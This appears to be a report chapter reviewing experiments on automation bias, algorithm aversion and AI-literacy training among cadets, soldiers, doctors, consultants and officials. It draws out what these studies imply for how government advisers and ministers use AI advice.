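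Cadets also paid attention to how well tested the adviser was. They changed their answers 8.5% of the time when the adviser had undergone extensive testing and 4.6% of the time when it was still in testing. Whether it was an AI or a human made almost no difference. The young people from the 2022 survey changed their answers about as often whichever description they read. (The paper's summary statistics put overall switching about twice as high in both groups, so the contrast is more reliable than the exact rates.)

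Kahn and colleagues interpret this as justified confidence, meaning that cadets expect about as much from a system as its performance warrants. Outside the experiment, trusting a well-tested system more would usually be sensible, since it should be more accurate. But here the description the cadets responded to had no bearing on accuracy, because the researchers had set right and wrong advice at random for both kinds of adviser. An official who reads in a brief that a tool "has been extensively tested" likewise can't tell from that phrase how accurate it is, and should ask what the tests covered and how often the tool was wrong.

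### Did training cause the difference?

Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) presents the result as good news about training, but the study did not train anyone. The article also makes two less serious mistakes. It describes the adviser as a chatbot, although participants saw only a brief recommendation about an aircraft. It also reports that 87.7% of cadets saw beneficial applications for AI, but that figure is the percentage who agreed minus the percentage who disagreed.

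Kahn and colleagues compared two existing groups, West Point cadets and members of the public, which differed in many ways besides their training. West Point had selected the cadets, and they had chosen a military career. Men made up 72% of the cadets and 43% of the public sample. The cadets attended an American academy, while the public sample came from nine countries. The statistical model adjusted for sex and age but not for country.

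The two surveys also took place three years apart, and chatbots spread widely in between. Seeing chatbots make mistakes in those years could have made young people everywhere warier of advice from an AI. Kahn and colleagues argue that the gap hardly matters, because identifying an aircraft from its wings and tail requires no knowledge of technology and most people still know little about AI. The first point is reasonable about the task, but the question is how people treat the AI's advice. Kahn and colleagues themselves attribute part of the cadets' higher AI scores to greater exposure since 2022.

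Skill at the task may be the biggest problem. The public scored 52% in practice, about what guessing would give with two possible answers. Someone guessing loses nothing by adopting another person's answer, while a cadet who can identify the aircraft has good reason to resist. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but five rounds measure skill only roughly, so the adjustment may have removed only part of skill's effect.

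Skill at identifying aircraft could also explain why the cadets noticed how well tested the adviser was. In the 2022 survey, people with the best practice scores changed their answers about 20% of the time after advice from a well-tested AI and 16% of the time when the AI was still in testing. People with poor scores made little distinction between the two.

The study's only measure of AI learning, a score for background in AI, does not support the explanation that learning about AI protected the cadets. Background made no detectable difference to errors once the researchers accounted for which group a person belonged to. This does not rule out an effect of training. The researchers modeled a straight-line relationship, which could miss a rise followed by a fall like the one Horowitz and Kahn reported. West Point may also teach habits of checking that the score does not capture.

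Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove that training made the difference, but their conclusion suggests that training can reduce these biases. Horowitz told Defense One that such training "could be effective" and that the cadets' preparation was probably not typical of the military. West Point could test the idea quite easily by randomly assigning half of a year group to learn about AI advice in the autumn and the other half in the spring, and giving everyone the aircraft task in between.

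### When soldiers prefer a human source

A larger military study found outright aversion to AI. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky, reports experiments with Israeli military personnel. According to its abstract, which the security specialist Bruce Schneier reprinted in *AI for Military Support* (2026), the researchers closely replicated an AI tool used in military targeting and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 people. The University of Haifa's outline of the project, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, describes a comparison of the same kind of target intelligence from an AI and from human analysts. The researchers wanted to know whether people would defer to the AI because it seemed objective, or prefer the human source because they worried about the AI's limits and about who would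 answer for its mistakes.

Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, describes an experiment in which participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers rather than AI, especially when the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. This gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias, which many legal scholars had assumed would make human approval a formality. Shereshevsky warns against reading too much into a single study.

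This is important evidence that soldiers do not simply defer to machines, but it shows less about whether they judge the machine's advice well. The researchers compared approval of strikes proposed by an AI with approval of strikes proposed by people. A lower approval rate for the AI is a mistake only if its targets were at least as sound. Soldiers could also trust the AI less than a human analyst and still approve too many of its bad recommendations, if they approve too many of the analyst's as well.

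The extra information may have helped participants recognise which of the AI's recommendations were sound, or it may just have made them more comfortable with the AI. In the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, fuller explanations led people to follow more of both the good and the bad advice. A course that taught officers to read a targeting tool's explanations would need to include some persuasive explanations for wrong targets. Otherwise its organisers could mistake greater willingness to use the tool for better judgement.

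Some soldiers seem to ignore AI. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, tested 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy in 2024. Each watched 12 short films of a stranger approaching friendly troops, carrying, for instance, a rifle or a camera, and decided whether to shoot. Some films carried labels like those of an AI system that recognises objects, and some of those labels were wrong. What the stranger carried often affected how well the trainees decided, but the labels made no statistically significant difference, whether right, wrong or missing. With so few participants, the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

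Dobos and colleagues suggest that the officers trusted their own eyes. They also note that they had told all participants at the start that the labels might be wrong, which may have led some to disregard the labels. Because everyone received this warning, the experiment cannot show whether it had that effect. The possibility should still worry course designers, because a general warning that AI makes mistakes is the easiest lesson to teach, and it could work like Course A.

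### What senior officers say they trust

The people in these experiments were mostly young or held no senior command. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed a much more senior group, officers attending the US Army and Naval War Colleges, from whom the US military will draw its generals and admirals. Most were between 36 and 55 years old. In October 2023 he gave each officer nine descriptions of a new AI technology that the US Army was using in a large war. He randomly varied nine features, including the technology's purpose, precision and autonomy, the number of civilians it killed and the rules that governed it. This design, called a conjoint experiment, lets a researcher estimate how much each feature matters when many change at once.

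The officers rated their trust on a five-point scale, which Lushenko converted to a scale from 0 to 1. Average trust was 0.70 for the most precise technology and 0.59 for the least precise. It was 0.68 when humans and the AI shared control and 0.59 when the AI was fully autonomous. Civilian deaths affected trust most, lowering it to 0.47 when deaths were highest. Officers also trusted the technology more when international rules governed it than when no rules did. Whether China or Russia had also adopted it made no clear difference to their trust.

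Averages like these can hide strong individual views. One officer wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is." A course that only presented accuracy figures would probably do little for this officer, who might benefit more from practice cases in which rejecting the tool's advice turned out to be a mistake.

The survey is less informative about decisions in a war room. Officers read about a battlefield technology and what happened when the army used it, including how many civilians died, whereas a leader has to decide before knowing the results. The officers also received no advice to accept or reject, so the survey could not measure automation bias or aversion in the usual way. Lushenko acknowledges that it did not reproduce the anxiety and lack of sleep of a crisis. He suggests that researchers who doubt whether his findings apply to strategy could repeat the survey with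 scenarios about deterrence or ending a war.

### Why the results differ and what they mean for ministers

Part of the disagreement arises because researchers measured "aversion" differently. At West Point it meant failing to switch to a correct answer, and in the Israeli experiments it meant approving fewer strikes when an AI had supplied the intelligence. Lushenko asked officers how much they trusted a technology. A person could easily be averse by one of these measures and not by another.

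The tasks differed as well. Participants in the aircraft game and the Australian films could look at the evidence themselves, so they had an alternative to the AI. The Israeli participants were judging intelligence that someone else had gathered, so it was natural for them to care about the source. They were also deciding whether to approve a strike that might kill civilians, which could explain why they preferred a human source while the cadets had no clear preference. But the two groups also differed in nationality, experience and the system they used, so nobody can tell from these studies how much of the contrast the stakes explain. A researcher could find out by giving the same soldiers both tasks.

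The aircraft experiments are the least relevant to ministers. Horowitz and Kahn defend their use of the general public partly on the grounds that relatively junior military personnel identify aircraft, not "elites working in the White House". That is a good argument for applying the results to operators, but it also implies that they are weak evidence about a head of government, who would more likely have to decide something like whether to retaliate after someone else had identified the aircraft. The head of government would have no picture to check, but would have advisers to question and perhaps several hours to do it.

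None of the surveys tested what happens when a tool fails to mention something. In the aircraft task, participants who received no recommendation could not revise their answer, so Kahn and colleagues could not measure errors of omission. Ministers who rely on briefs are especially exposed to these errors.

Surveys also test people individually, whereas governments make rules about how their staff use AI. Kahn and colleagues note that standard procedures could require personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy justifies. A well-trained officer might then recognise a bad recommendation and still have to follow it. Whoever wrote the procedure would need training most, and in a government department that could well be a senior official who never uses the tool.

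## Randomised trials with trained professionals

A randomised trial avoids the main weakness of the West Point comparison because chance decides who joins which group. A large difference in results therefore probably comes from something the researchers gave only one group. This means a trial can measure the effect of training only if some participants get the training and others do not. In three trials with doctors in Pakistan, everyone had taken a course in AI and the researchers varied something else, so the trials did not measure the effect of the course.

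### Three trials with doctors who had taken an AI course

Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, Ayesha Ali and colleagues, who work at Lahore University of Management Sciences (LUMS) and at medical institutions in the city, ran all three trials. They admitted only doctors with at least ten hours of training on a language model, including hands-on practice. In the two earlier trials the doctors had completed a 20-hour course. According to LUMS and to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, the course taught:

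- what language models can do
- prompt engineering, which means wording requests so that the model gives useful answers
- how to evaluate the model's output critically
- how to recognise when the model gets things wrong

A government department would probably choose much the same topics for its own staff. But a teacher could cover all four without giving participants a series of cases and telling them after each one whether the model was right. People may need that feedback to learn where a tool fails.

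The earliest trial ran from December 2024 to May 2025 and tested the effect of access to GPT-4o. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports that half the doctors could use GPT-4o as well as conventional resources, while the other half had conventional resources only. Each doctor had 75 minutes for up to six written cases. Those with GPT-4o scored 71.4% on average and those without it 42.6%, a gap of 27.5 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The preprint gives the number of doctors randomised, 60, while the published account gives 58 because two did not finish. Both groups took about ten minutes per case, so GPT-4o saved almost no time.

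Akhtar (2025), in *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support*, set out the marking scheme in advance. Doctors listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, chose the most likely, and proposed up to three next steps. Choosing the best diagnosis earned only two points, and the rest came from the reasoning around it. An official who sets out three explanations for a rise in homelessness, weighs the evidence for each and says what to find out next is doing similar work.

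GPT-4o working alone scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who were using it. The doctors may have rejected some good advice out of algorithm aversion, but the gap may also come from the marking scheme, because a language model fills in every list at length, while a doctor with ten minutes may stop after two findings. The doctors outscored the model in 31% of cases, and Qazi told LUMS that these involved warning signs and context that the AI seemed to have missed. Copying the model throughout would have raised the doctors' average score but lost what they contributed in those cases.

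In the summer of 2025 the group ran a trial in which 44 doctors could consult GPT-4o's recommendations on six cases. Half the doctors received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of the doctors in both groups consulted the recommendations. The trial's registry entry, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes the errors as subtle but clinically significant, and as ones that trained doctors should be able to identify.

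Doctors with error-free advice scored 84.9%, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%. The adjusted gap was 14.0 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.3 to 19.7. The doctors' top diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

The average over six cases does not show how much each error lowered scores. Both groups saw the same sound advice on the three cases without errors. If they did equally well on those, the loss on the flawed cases must have averaged about 28 points. But some doctors may have spotted an error, lost faith in the tool and ignored good advice on later cases. Part of the gap would then reflect aversion, which the overall score cannot separate from the harm of following flawed advice.

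Half the recommendations were wrong, far more than an official should expect from a good tool on ordinary questions. If only one recommendation in 20 were wrong and each error lowered the score by the same 28 points, the average score would fall by 1.4 points. The loss per error might be greater in practice, because people who rarely see a mistake may stop looking for one.

Both groups in the trial had access to AI advice, but some summaries get the comparison group wrong. Qazi's talk outline, *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?*, describes the 14-point drop as relative to "unassisted physicians", and the healthcare newsletter AI-Rx attributes it to "AI exposure". A minister who read either summary could conclude that trained doctors do worse with AI than without it, which the trial did not test. In the access trial, the doctors with AI did far better.

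Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested a remedy in their latest trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, posted in June 2026. Seventy-two trained doctors judged six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and this time every doctor received three wrong ones. Half the doctors also saw the tool's accuracy on standard medical tests, and a rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. They scored 7.6 points higher than the rest. The confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 13.9, so the true benefit could be very small or nearly twice the estimate.

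The trial's plan, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, explains how the light worked. Three language models from different companies each produced a confidence rating for the recommendation. The light was red if the average rating was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, green if it was 100%, and orange if it was in between.

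The doctors saw the accuracy figure and the light together, so the result does not show which of them helped. The light probably helped more, because a doctor who knows that a tool is right nine times out of ten still has to work out which answers are wrong. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes how a model can answer one question correctly and fail on another that looks much the same, so that good average accuracy tells the user little about a particular answer.

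The planted errors may also have made the light look more reliable than it would be with natural ones. Because the researchers had altered the recommendations, the three rating models had a fair chance of detecting the errors. A mistake that ChatGPT-5.1 made on its own would be harder for them to detect, because one of the three was GPT-5.1 itself and the others may miss some of the same errors. Two matching verdicts from one model falsely reassured buyers in the used-car experiment, and a green light on a mistake that the models share could do the same to a doctor.

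### How much did the course help?

The three designs have one column in common.

| Trial | Doctors analysed | Who had taken an AI course | What chance decided | Effect on score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | 58 | Everyone | Whether the doctor could use GPT-4o | +27.5 |
| Seeded errors | 44 | Everyone | Whether three of the six recommendations were wrong | −14.0 |
| Traffic light | 72 | Everyone | Whether the doctor saw the accuracy figure and the light | +7.6 |

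None of these differences is an effect of training. The seeded-error trial shows that doctors still follow bad advice after 20 hours of instruction, but it does not show how many errors they would have missed without the course.

The 27.5-point gain came from giving GPT-4o to doctors who had all already taken the course, so it does not measure the effect of the training. The outline of Qazi's talk wrongly attributes the gain to "a structured AI literacy intervention".

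Supporters of training could cite an earlier American trial, reported in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh and colleagues, 2024), that randomised 50 doctors without requiring any AI course and found no significant benefit from a language model. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, gives the median scores as 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Goh and colleagues suggested that poor prompting might be one reason the doctors gained so little. If so, prompting lessons might explain the large gain among the doctors in Pakistan.

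The review notes that the American trial never tested this explanation. The doctors in Pakistan also scored 42.6% without AI, compared with 74% for the Americans, so they had far more room to improve, and they used a newer model. As with West Point, the two groups differ in many ways besides their training.

An exercise with medical students has a similar gap. Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, gave 185 second-year students a lecture on what AI can and cannot do. The students then ranked possible diagnoses for a case, consulted a chatbot and ranked them again. Accuracy improved for 65 students and worsened for 26. Both groups reported more influence from the AI than the students whose accuracy stayed the same. They had noticed that the AI changed their minds but seemed unable to tell whether their answers had improved. Because every student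 heard the lecture, the exercise cannot show whether it helped.

### Trials that randomised the training

*Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of training, but the participants were members of the public rather than professionals. The researchers recruited American adults online in December 2025 and kept 274 for the analysis. About half took a 15-minute tutorial, playing the part of a language model in training. They predicted the next word of a sentence, imitated model answers, and chose the better of two replies. After each choice they read a short lesson, for instance on why models invent facts. Some examples showed how a model uses emotional appeals and personal details to persuade. The other half watched a video on the history of AI.

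Each participant then used one of three chatbots. One asked for a donation to Save the Children, one asked for money without naming a specific cause, and one recommended hotels, some of them labelled "featured". Participants knew that no real money was involved. The tutorial reduced their odds of going along with the chatbot by 42%. In the control group, 32.4% of people paid the chatbot that named no cause, and a 42% cut in the odds would lower that share to about 22%. The effect only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.045).

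The tutorial also raised people's ratings of their own AI literacy, from about 51 to 55 on a scale that ends at 70. But people who rated themselves more highly were no harder to persuade, and neither were people who trusted AI less, so the resistance apparently came from a change that the questionnaire did not measure. A department that judged a course by literacy scores could therefore keep one that changed nobody's behaviour or drop one that worked.

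The tutorial made both the charity's request and the suspicious one less persuasive. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that it seems to build a general resistance that does not distinguish manipulation from legitimate persuasion, much like Course A, the hypothetical course that taught only suspicion. They also see some signs of discernment, because among people who agreed to pay, those who had taken the tutorial gave more to the charity (about $72 against $63) and less to the suspicious chatbot ($43 against $61). But these figures exclude everyone who refused, and the tutorial affected who refused. The pattern is therefore weak evidence of better judgement, since the people left in each group may not be comparable.

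Fan and colleagues tested people immediately after the tutorial and say later studies should check whether the effect lasts. An official might not encounter a persuasive chatbot until months after such a tutorial.

Of the professionals studied, management consultants are the most similar to ministerial advisers. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, which hires about 1% of its applicants. One group had no AI, one had GPT-4, and the training group had GPT-4 and a short overview of prompt engineering.

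About half the consultants did a task that the researchers had designed so that GPT-4 would get it wrong. According to Somers in *How generative AI can boost highly skilled workers' productivity*, these consultants used financial data and comments from interviews to write a memo of 500 to 750 words telling a chief executive which of three brands to invest in.

| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and overview |
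|---|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendation | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Average time | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Coherence score | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

The consultants who received the overview worked fastest and wrote the most coherent memos, but they were also wrong most often. A minister reading one of those memos would have had no reason to doubt it. Dell'Acqua told Somers that people would "switch off their brains and follow what AI recommends".

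The 11-point gap between the two groups with GPT-4 might be due to chance, since each group had about 120 people and the gap's standard error is roughly six points. On tasks that GPT-4 could do well, people given the overview did slightly better work, scoring 5.9 for quality against 5.7 for those with GPT-4 alone. If both differences are real, the overview made people more willing to accept the tool's advice but no better at telling good advice from bad, which helped on tasks the tool did well and hurt on tasks it did badly.

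The experiment is outdated as evidence about today's tools, because it used GPT-4, the best model available in June 2023, and a current model might well solve the brand problem. The warning about course content is less dated. Prompt engineering is a popular topic because people can use it immediately, but by itself it teaches them how to get more out of a tool, not when to stop using it. The role-playing tutorial seems to have made people more resistant and the prompting overview may have made them more reliant, but neither experiment showed that training made people better at telling good advice from bad.

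### Whether better tools would do more than training

The newsletter AI-Rx takes the seeded-error trial as proof that automation bias "isn't an education problem". It argues that training teaches people what to do, while automation bias affects whether they do it. The argument has some force, because the doctors had the medical knowledge to spot the errors and had taken a course that told them to look. The traffic light improved the scores of doctors who had also been trained, perhaps because it drew their attention to a doubtful recommendation as they read it.

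But the trial had no untrained doctors for comparison, and it tested only one kind of course. A course that made doctors practise on deliberately planted errors and told them each time what they had missed might do better than one built around prompting and general principles.

Changes to a tool can also backfire. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 doctors raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6% with a language model's help. When the model's answer carried a supporting citation, they switched to right advice 77% of the time, compared with 34% without one. But they resisted wrong advice only 35% of the time, compared with 92% without a citation. Their sensitivity, which in signal detection theory measures the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, fell from about 0.99 to 0.35. The doctors treated the citation as a sign that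 the answer was right. The answers with citations may have differed from the others in other ways, so the citation may not account for all of the change. Even so, many departments would regard citations as an obvious safety feature and might insist on them when buying a tool.

The format of an explanation can matter too. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* describes an experiment in which 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases. Step-by-step reasoning from the model improved their accuracy most, while a list of possible diagnoses made them more likely to follow wrong advice. Policy tools often present a list of options, so it is worth testing whether officials react in the same way.

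Somers reports that researchers on the consultants' study want both interfaces that make these traps less likely and an initial training period in which workers learn where the tool does well or badly and get feedback on their own performance. Design and training cover each other's gaps. A warning light still helps a tired adviser who has forgotten the course, but only in a tool that has one. An adviser reading a consultancy's report has no warning light and has to rely on habit. Someone also has to teach staff that green means three models agreed, which is weaker than a human check.

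The traffic-light trial is evidence that a display can help doctors who have already been trained. It might not work as well for untrained doctors, who might trust a green light too readily. Researchers could test this by comparing four groups, given the course, the light, both or neither. For now, a department that could afford only one would have a slightly better case for the light, because a randomised trial has measured its benefit. That assumes the department could obtain a light that flags the tool's own mistakes as well as it flags planted ones.

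### From the clinic to the ministry

Much of what these doctors did resembles a policy adviser's work. They read a page of mixed evidence, had about 12 minutes per case, chose whether to consult the AI, and received its advice as fluent prose. They were educated and working in their own field. If they followed bad advice that contradicted their own knowledge, policy advisers very probably do too.

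Advisers may be worse placed than doctors to catch an error. A doctor can check a recommendation against the patient's symptoms and years of practice, while a civil servant who recently moved from transport to pensions has little to check it against. The seeded errors were ones that a trained doctor should recognise, but many government briefs fall outside the field an adviser knows well.

The larger difference is that the diagnostic cases had known answers. A medical trial closer to policy work is *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, in which 92 American doctors answered questions about treating and managing patients. There was often no clear right answer, so the researchers marked the responses with an expert rubric. Doctors with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it. Like the access trial, this one randomised access to the tool and not training in how to use it.

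The traffic light would also be harder to build. Its red threshold came from ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical datasets. A tool that answers factual questions about benefits or licences could have a similar threshold, since the Open Data Institute has already built a test on UK public services. There is no obvious equivalent for a recommendation on housing reform. The rating models also assess only what the tool has written, so a recommendation that omits a legal obstacle might still be rated green.

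Finally, the doctors read the AI's advice themselves, whereas a minister may read it in a brief written by an adviser. If the adviser sees an orange warning light but pastes only the recommendation into the brief, the minister reads a confident paragraph without the warning. A department that adopts such a display would need to require advisers to include the warning whenever they copy the recommendation.

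## Laboratory experiments on how people learn where a tool fails

A training course mixes lectures, demonstrations and practice, so a trial comparing trained doctors with untrained ones would not show which part worked. Laboratory experiments can vary one part at a time. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people use an AI adviser repeatedly and varied whether they found out if it had been right.

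Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions about science, logic and probability, and rated their confidence in each answer. One question was whether a billiard ball or the Earth, shrunk to the same size, would be smoother. Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, usually a language model, for up to five minutes each, and answered again. The researchers told the adviser which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, the adviser argued for the correct answer every time, half of the time or never, depending on the participant's group. The researchers used the fifth to test how far participants still followed the adviser.

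### What ground-truth feedback teaches

In the first experiment, 123 psychology students learned the correct answer after every conversation. On the final question, which they felt unsure about, the adviser always disagreed with them. It persuaded 95% of those whose adviser had always been right, 80% of those whose adviser had been right half of the time, and 61% of those whose adviser had always been wrong. In a second experiment, 128 students got no feedback, and the adviser persuaded 90%, 88% and 89% of the corresponding groups, even though it had given the last group four wrong answers in a row.

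The third experiment, with 420 students, assigned feedback at random and used a harder test. The final question was the question each student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer. Some students saw only a one-line hint from the AI, with no conversation.

| Share who switched to the wrong answer | Adviser previously always right | Adviser previously always wrong |
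|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| One-line hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| One-line hint, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

Students who received feedback learned to resist the adviser that had always been wrong. Without feedback, 48% of those who talked to that adviser gave up a correct answer they had been almost certain of, compared with 38% for the other adviser. That gap could easily be due to chance, so the result shows only that students could not tell the two advisers apart, not that they preferred the bad one.

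The 67% is also an error rate, because those students followed the adviser when it was wrong. Feedback had taught them that the adviser was generally reliable, but they could not learn which of its answers to doubt because it had made no mistakes in the first four conversations. In signal detection terms, feedback had moved their threshold for accepting advice.

An accurate tool could have the same effect in a government department. Staff who checked every answer would find one correct answer after another, and they might have stopped checking by the time the tool made a serious mistake. Practice therefore needs deliberately planted errors as well as feedback, at least when the tool is accurate.

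In the fourth experiment, Jones and colleagues recruited American adults online and compared a language model with human advisers, giving feedback throughout. Participants agreed with the model in 83% of conversations and with the humans in 65%. The model was already that persuasive in the first conversation, before it had any track record. By the last conversation, a model that had been right half the time persuaded 55% of people, while one that had always been right persuaded 90%. The researchers conclude that trust in a language model starts high and falls only when people see it fail. If so, an introductory session that shows officials a series of impressive successes will probably teach them little they did not already assume.

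### Why use alone may not teach a tool's limits

Chivvis and Kavanagh expected hands-on practice to show users where a tool falls short. These experiments support this only when the practice includes ground-truth feedback. In the second experiment, people followed the adviser about as often in later conversations as in earlier ones. They rated the always-wrong adviser as incorrect more often than the always-right one, but this did not change how often they followed the advice.

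Many officials are in the same position as the group without feedback. People often consult a language model about things they do not know, so they have trouble noticing its errors. The results of policy decisions seldom come soon or clearly enough to reveal those errors.

Officials who use the tool may also misjudge their own performance. Koch's *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) reviews two experiments by Fernandes and colleagues in which people solved logic problems like those in law school admission tests. In the first, using a language model raised scores by about three points, but participants overestimated their scores by about four.

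Officials may do somewhat better than the students, who had five short conversations in one sitting with a model instructed to persuade them. An adviser might use a tool for months and get feedback by checking some of its claims. But people tend to check what looks odd, so an adviser could catch the obvious errors, miss the plausible ones and conclude that the tool makes only obvious errors.

Knowledge of the subject helps too. When Jones and colleagues pooled their experiments, people who were 50% confident in their first answer were about as easy to persuade of a falsehood as of the truth. At 90% confidence, arguments for the truth persuaded people about 17 percentage points more often than arguments for a falsehood, mainly because people who were both confident and correct were hard to persuade. An experienced pensions official may therefore learn much more from ordinary use of a tool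 on pensions than on trade.

### Learning how sure to be

People deciding whether to accept a tool's advice have to judge their own reliability as well as the tool's. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) tested whether they could learn this by watching an AI express uncertainty. In the experiment, 300 novices looked at pictures of white blood cells and estimated the probability that each was a blast, an immature cell that can be a sign of cancer. They saw the correct answer after each of their first 100 judgements and an AI's prediction after each of the next 100, then took a test with neither.

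All participants saw predictions from the same image classifier, which was right about 94% of the time, but each of three groups saw them in a different form. One group saw the classifier's original probabilities, which were too cautious for its accuracy because it had learned from human estimates. Another saw probabilities adjusted to match its accuracy, most of which were either 10% or lower or 90% or higher. The third saw only the word "blast" or "non-blast".

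Only the group that saw the cautious probabilities became better calibrated. Their calibration error, a component of the Brier score, fell from about 0.063 to 0.041. The other two groups were about as overconfident in the final test as at the start, despite 100 rounds of feedback showing the correct answers. Feedback on single answers may be too scattered to show people that they are generally overconfident.

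The cautious display did not make people noticeably better at telling the cells apart. Accuracy rose by about three percentage points in all three groups, with no clear difference between them. Calibration can improve without any improvement in discrimination if people lower their confidence in all cases.

To check this, the researchers used a statistical method that cancels any uniform shift in confidence, and looked for signs that people had become better at matching confidence to individual cells. The gain was slight and no larger in the groups that saw probabilities than in the group that saw only labels. Participants had picked up the AI's general level of caution, which happened to suit novices who were right about 70% of the time. The adjusted probabilities suited a system that was right 94% of the time.

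*Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* recommends that users always have access to the accurate probability and that any version altered for teaching be labelled, so a department should not secretly make its tool look less certain. The experiment tested people in the same session and without AI advice, so it does not show whether the improvement would last or make anyone better at using a tool.

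Training for intelligence analysts seems to work in a similar way. Kelly and Mandel (2024), in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, tested 70 Canadian analysts before and after a three-to-four-hour commercial online course. The course gave feedback on repeated quizzes and taught two main techniques. In the first, analysts imagined choosing between $1,000 if their answer was right and a wheel spin that paid $1,000 with a probability equal to their stated confidence. Anyone who preferred the wheel was too confident and should lower their stated confidence. In the second, analysts assumed their answer was wrong and explained why.

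The test questions were about the populations of large cities. When analysts had to give ranges that would contain the true figure 90% of the time, their ranges were far too narrow before the course and much better afterwards. But on true-or-false questions, they were underconfident before the course and more underconfident after it. Analysts who improved on one task were no more likely to improve on the other. There was no control group, but the pattern suggests that the course mostly made people less confident, even where they were already underconfident.

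If Kelly and Mandel had used only the range questions, the course would have looked highly effective. An organiser who tested AI training only with wrong recommendations could likewise overrate a course like Course A.

Encouraging general caution still helps people who are badly overconfident, as senior officials appear to be. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, surveyed nearly 2,000 military and civilian officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners, at colleges that train officers for the rank of colonel and above. When they gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true only 57% of the time. Before answering, a random subset spent about two minutes reading about the overconfidence of earlier groups. Their average Brier score was 0.274, against 0.291 for the rest (lower is better), and greater caution accounted for 91% of the improvement.

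This is unusually direct evidence that brief training can change how senior officials judge uncertainty, although Friedman tested them immediately after the training. The gain of about 6% is similar to that in *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016), where a longer course, still under an hour, improved scores by 6 to 11% in forecasting tournaments held over four years.

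Neither study involved AI advice, and humility about one's own judgement could affect reliance in either direction. Koch cites a study of 249 people in which those who overestimated their competence rejected AI advice they should have accepted, so some humility might reduce algorithm aversion. But Jones and colleagues found that the less confident people were, the more easily the adviser persuaded them, whether it was right or wrong. Calibration training should therefore cover the tool's reliability as well as that of officials' own judgement, or it might make them defer more.

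### Letting trainees experience failures

A more direct method is to let the tool fail during practice. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) tried this in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* with 24 engineering students, who ran a simulated spacecraft life-support system. In a four-hour session, the students learned to find and repair faults by hand. On another day they received an automated aid that sounded an alarm when something broke, named the fault and listed the repairs. The researchers warned everyone that the aid could fail.

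The aid detected and diagnosed all ten practice faults correctly for half of the students. For the other half, it gave no alarm for two of the ten. The students wrote down every fault they noticed, and the experimenter told them how well they had done after each 20-minute block, so nobody could overlook the aid's failures.

In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then failed to report the tenth. Of the students who had only been warned, 80% missed that fault, compared with 18% of those who had experienced failures during practice. When the aid later missed another fault, 22% of the first group and 18% of the second missed it too. The first group seems to have learned from one failure during the test what the second had learned in training. A ministry would presumably prefer its staff to learn this before a failure has serious consequences.

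On the last fault, the aid sounded the alarm but gave the wrong diagnosis, a failure the students had not practised handling. Almost the same share of each group followed the diagnosis, 74% of students overall. In an earlier experiment from the same laboratory, students who met false diagnoses in practice checked later diagnoses more carefully but did not watch the system more closely when the aid was silent. Each group had learned about the kind of failure it met in practice. Advisers who practise spotting invented citations may likewise be no better at noticing that a brief leaves out a legal obstacle, so a course should include errors of both commission and omission.

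About a fifth of the students who accepted the wrong diagnosis had opened all the information they needed to disprove it. In a debrief, instructors should therefore ask trainees both whether they looked at a source and what they concluded from it.

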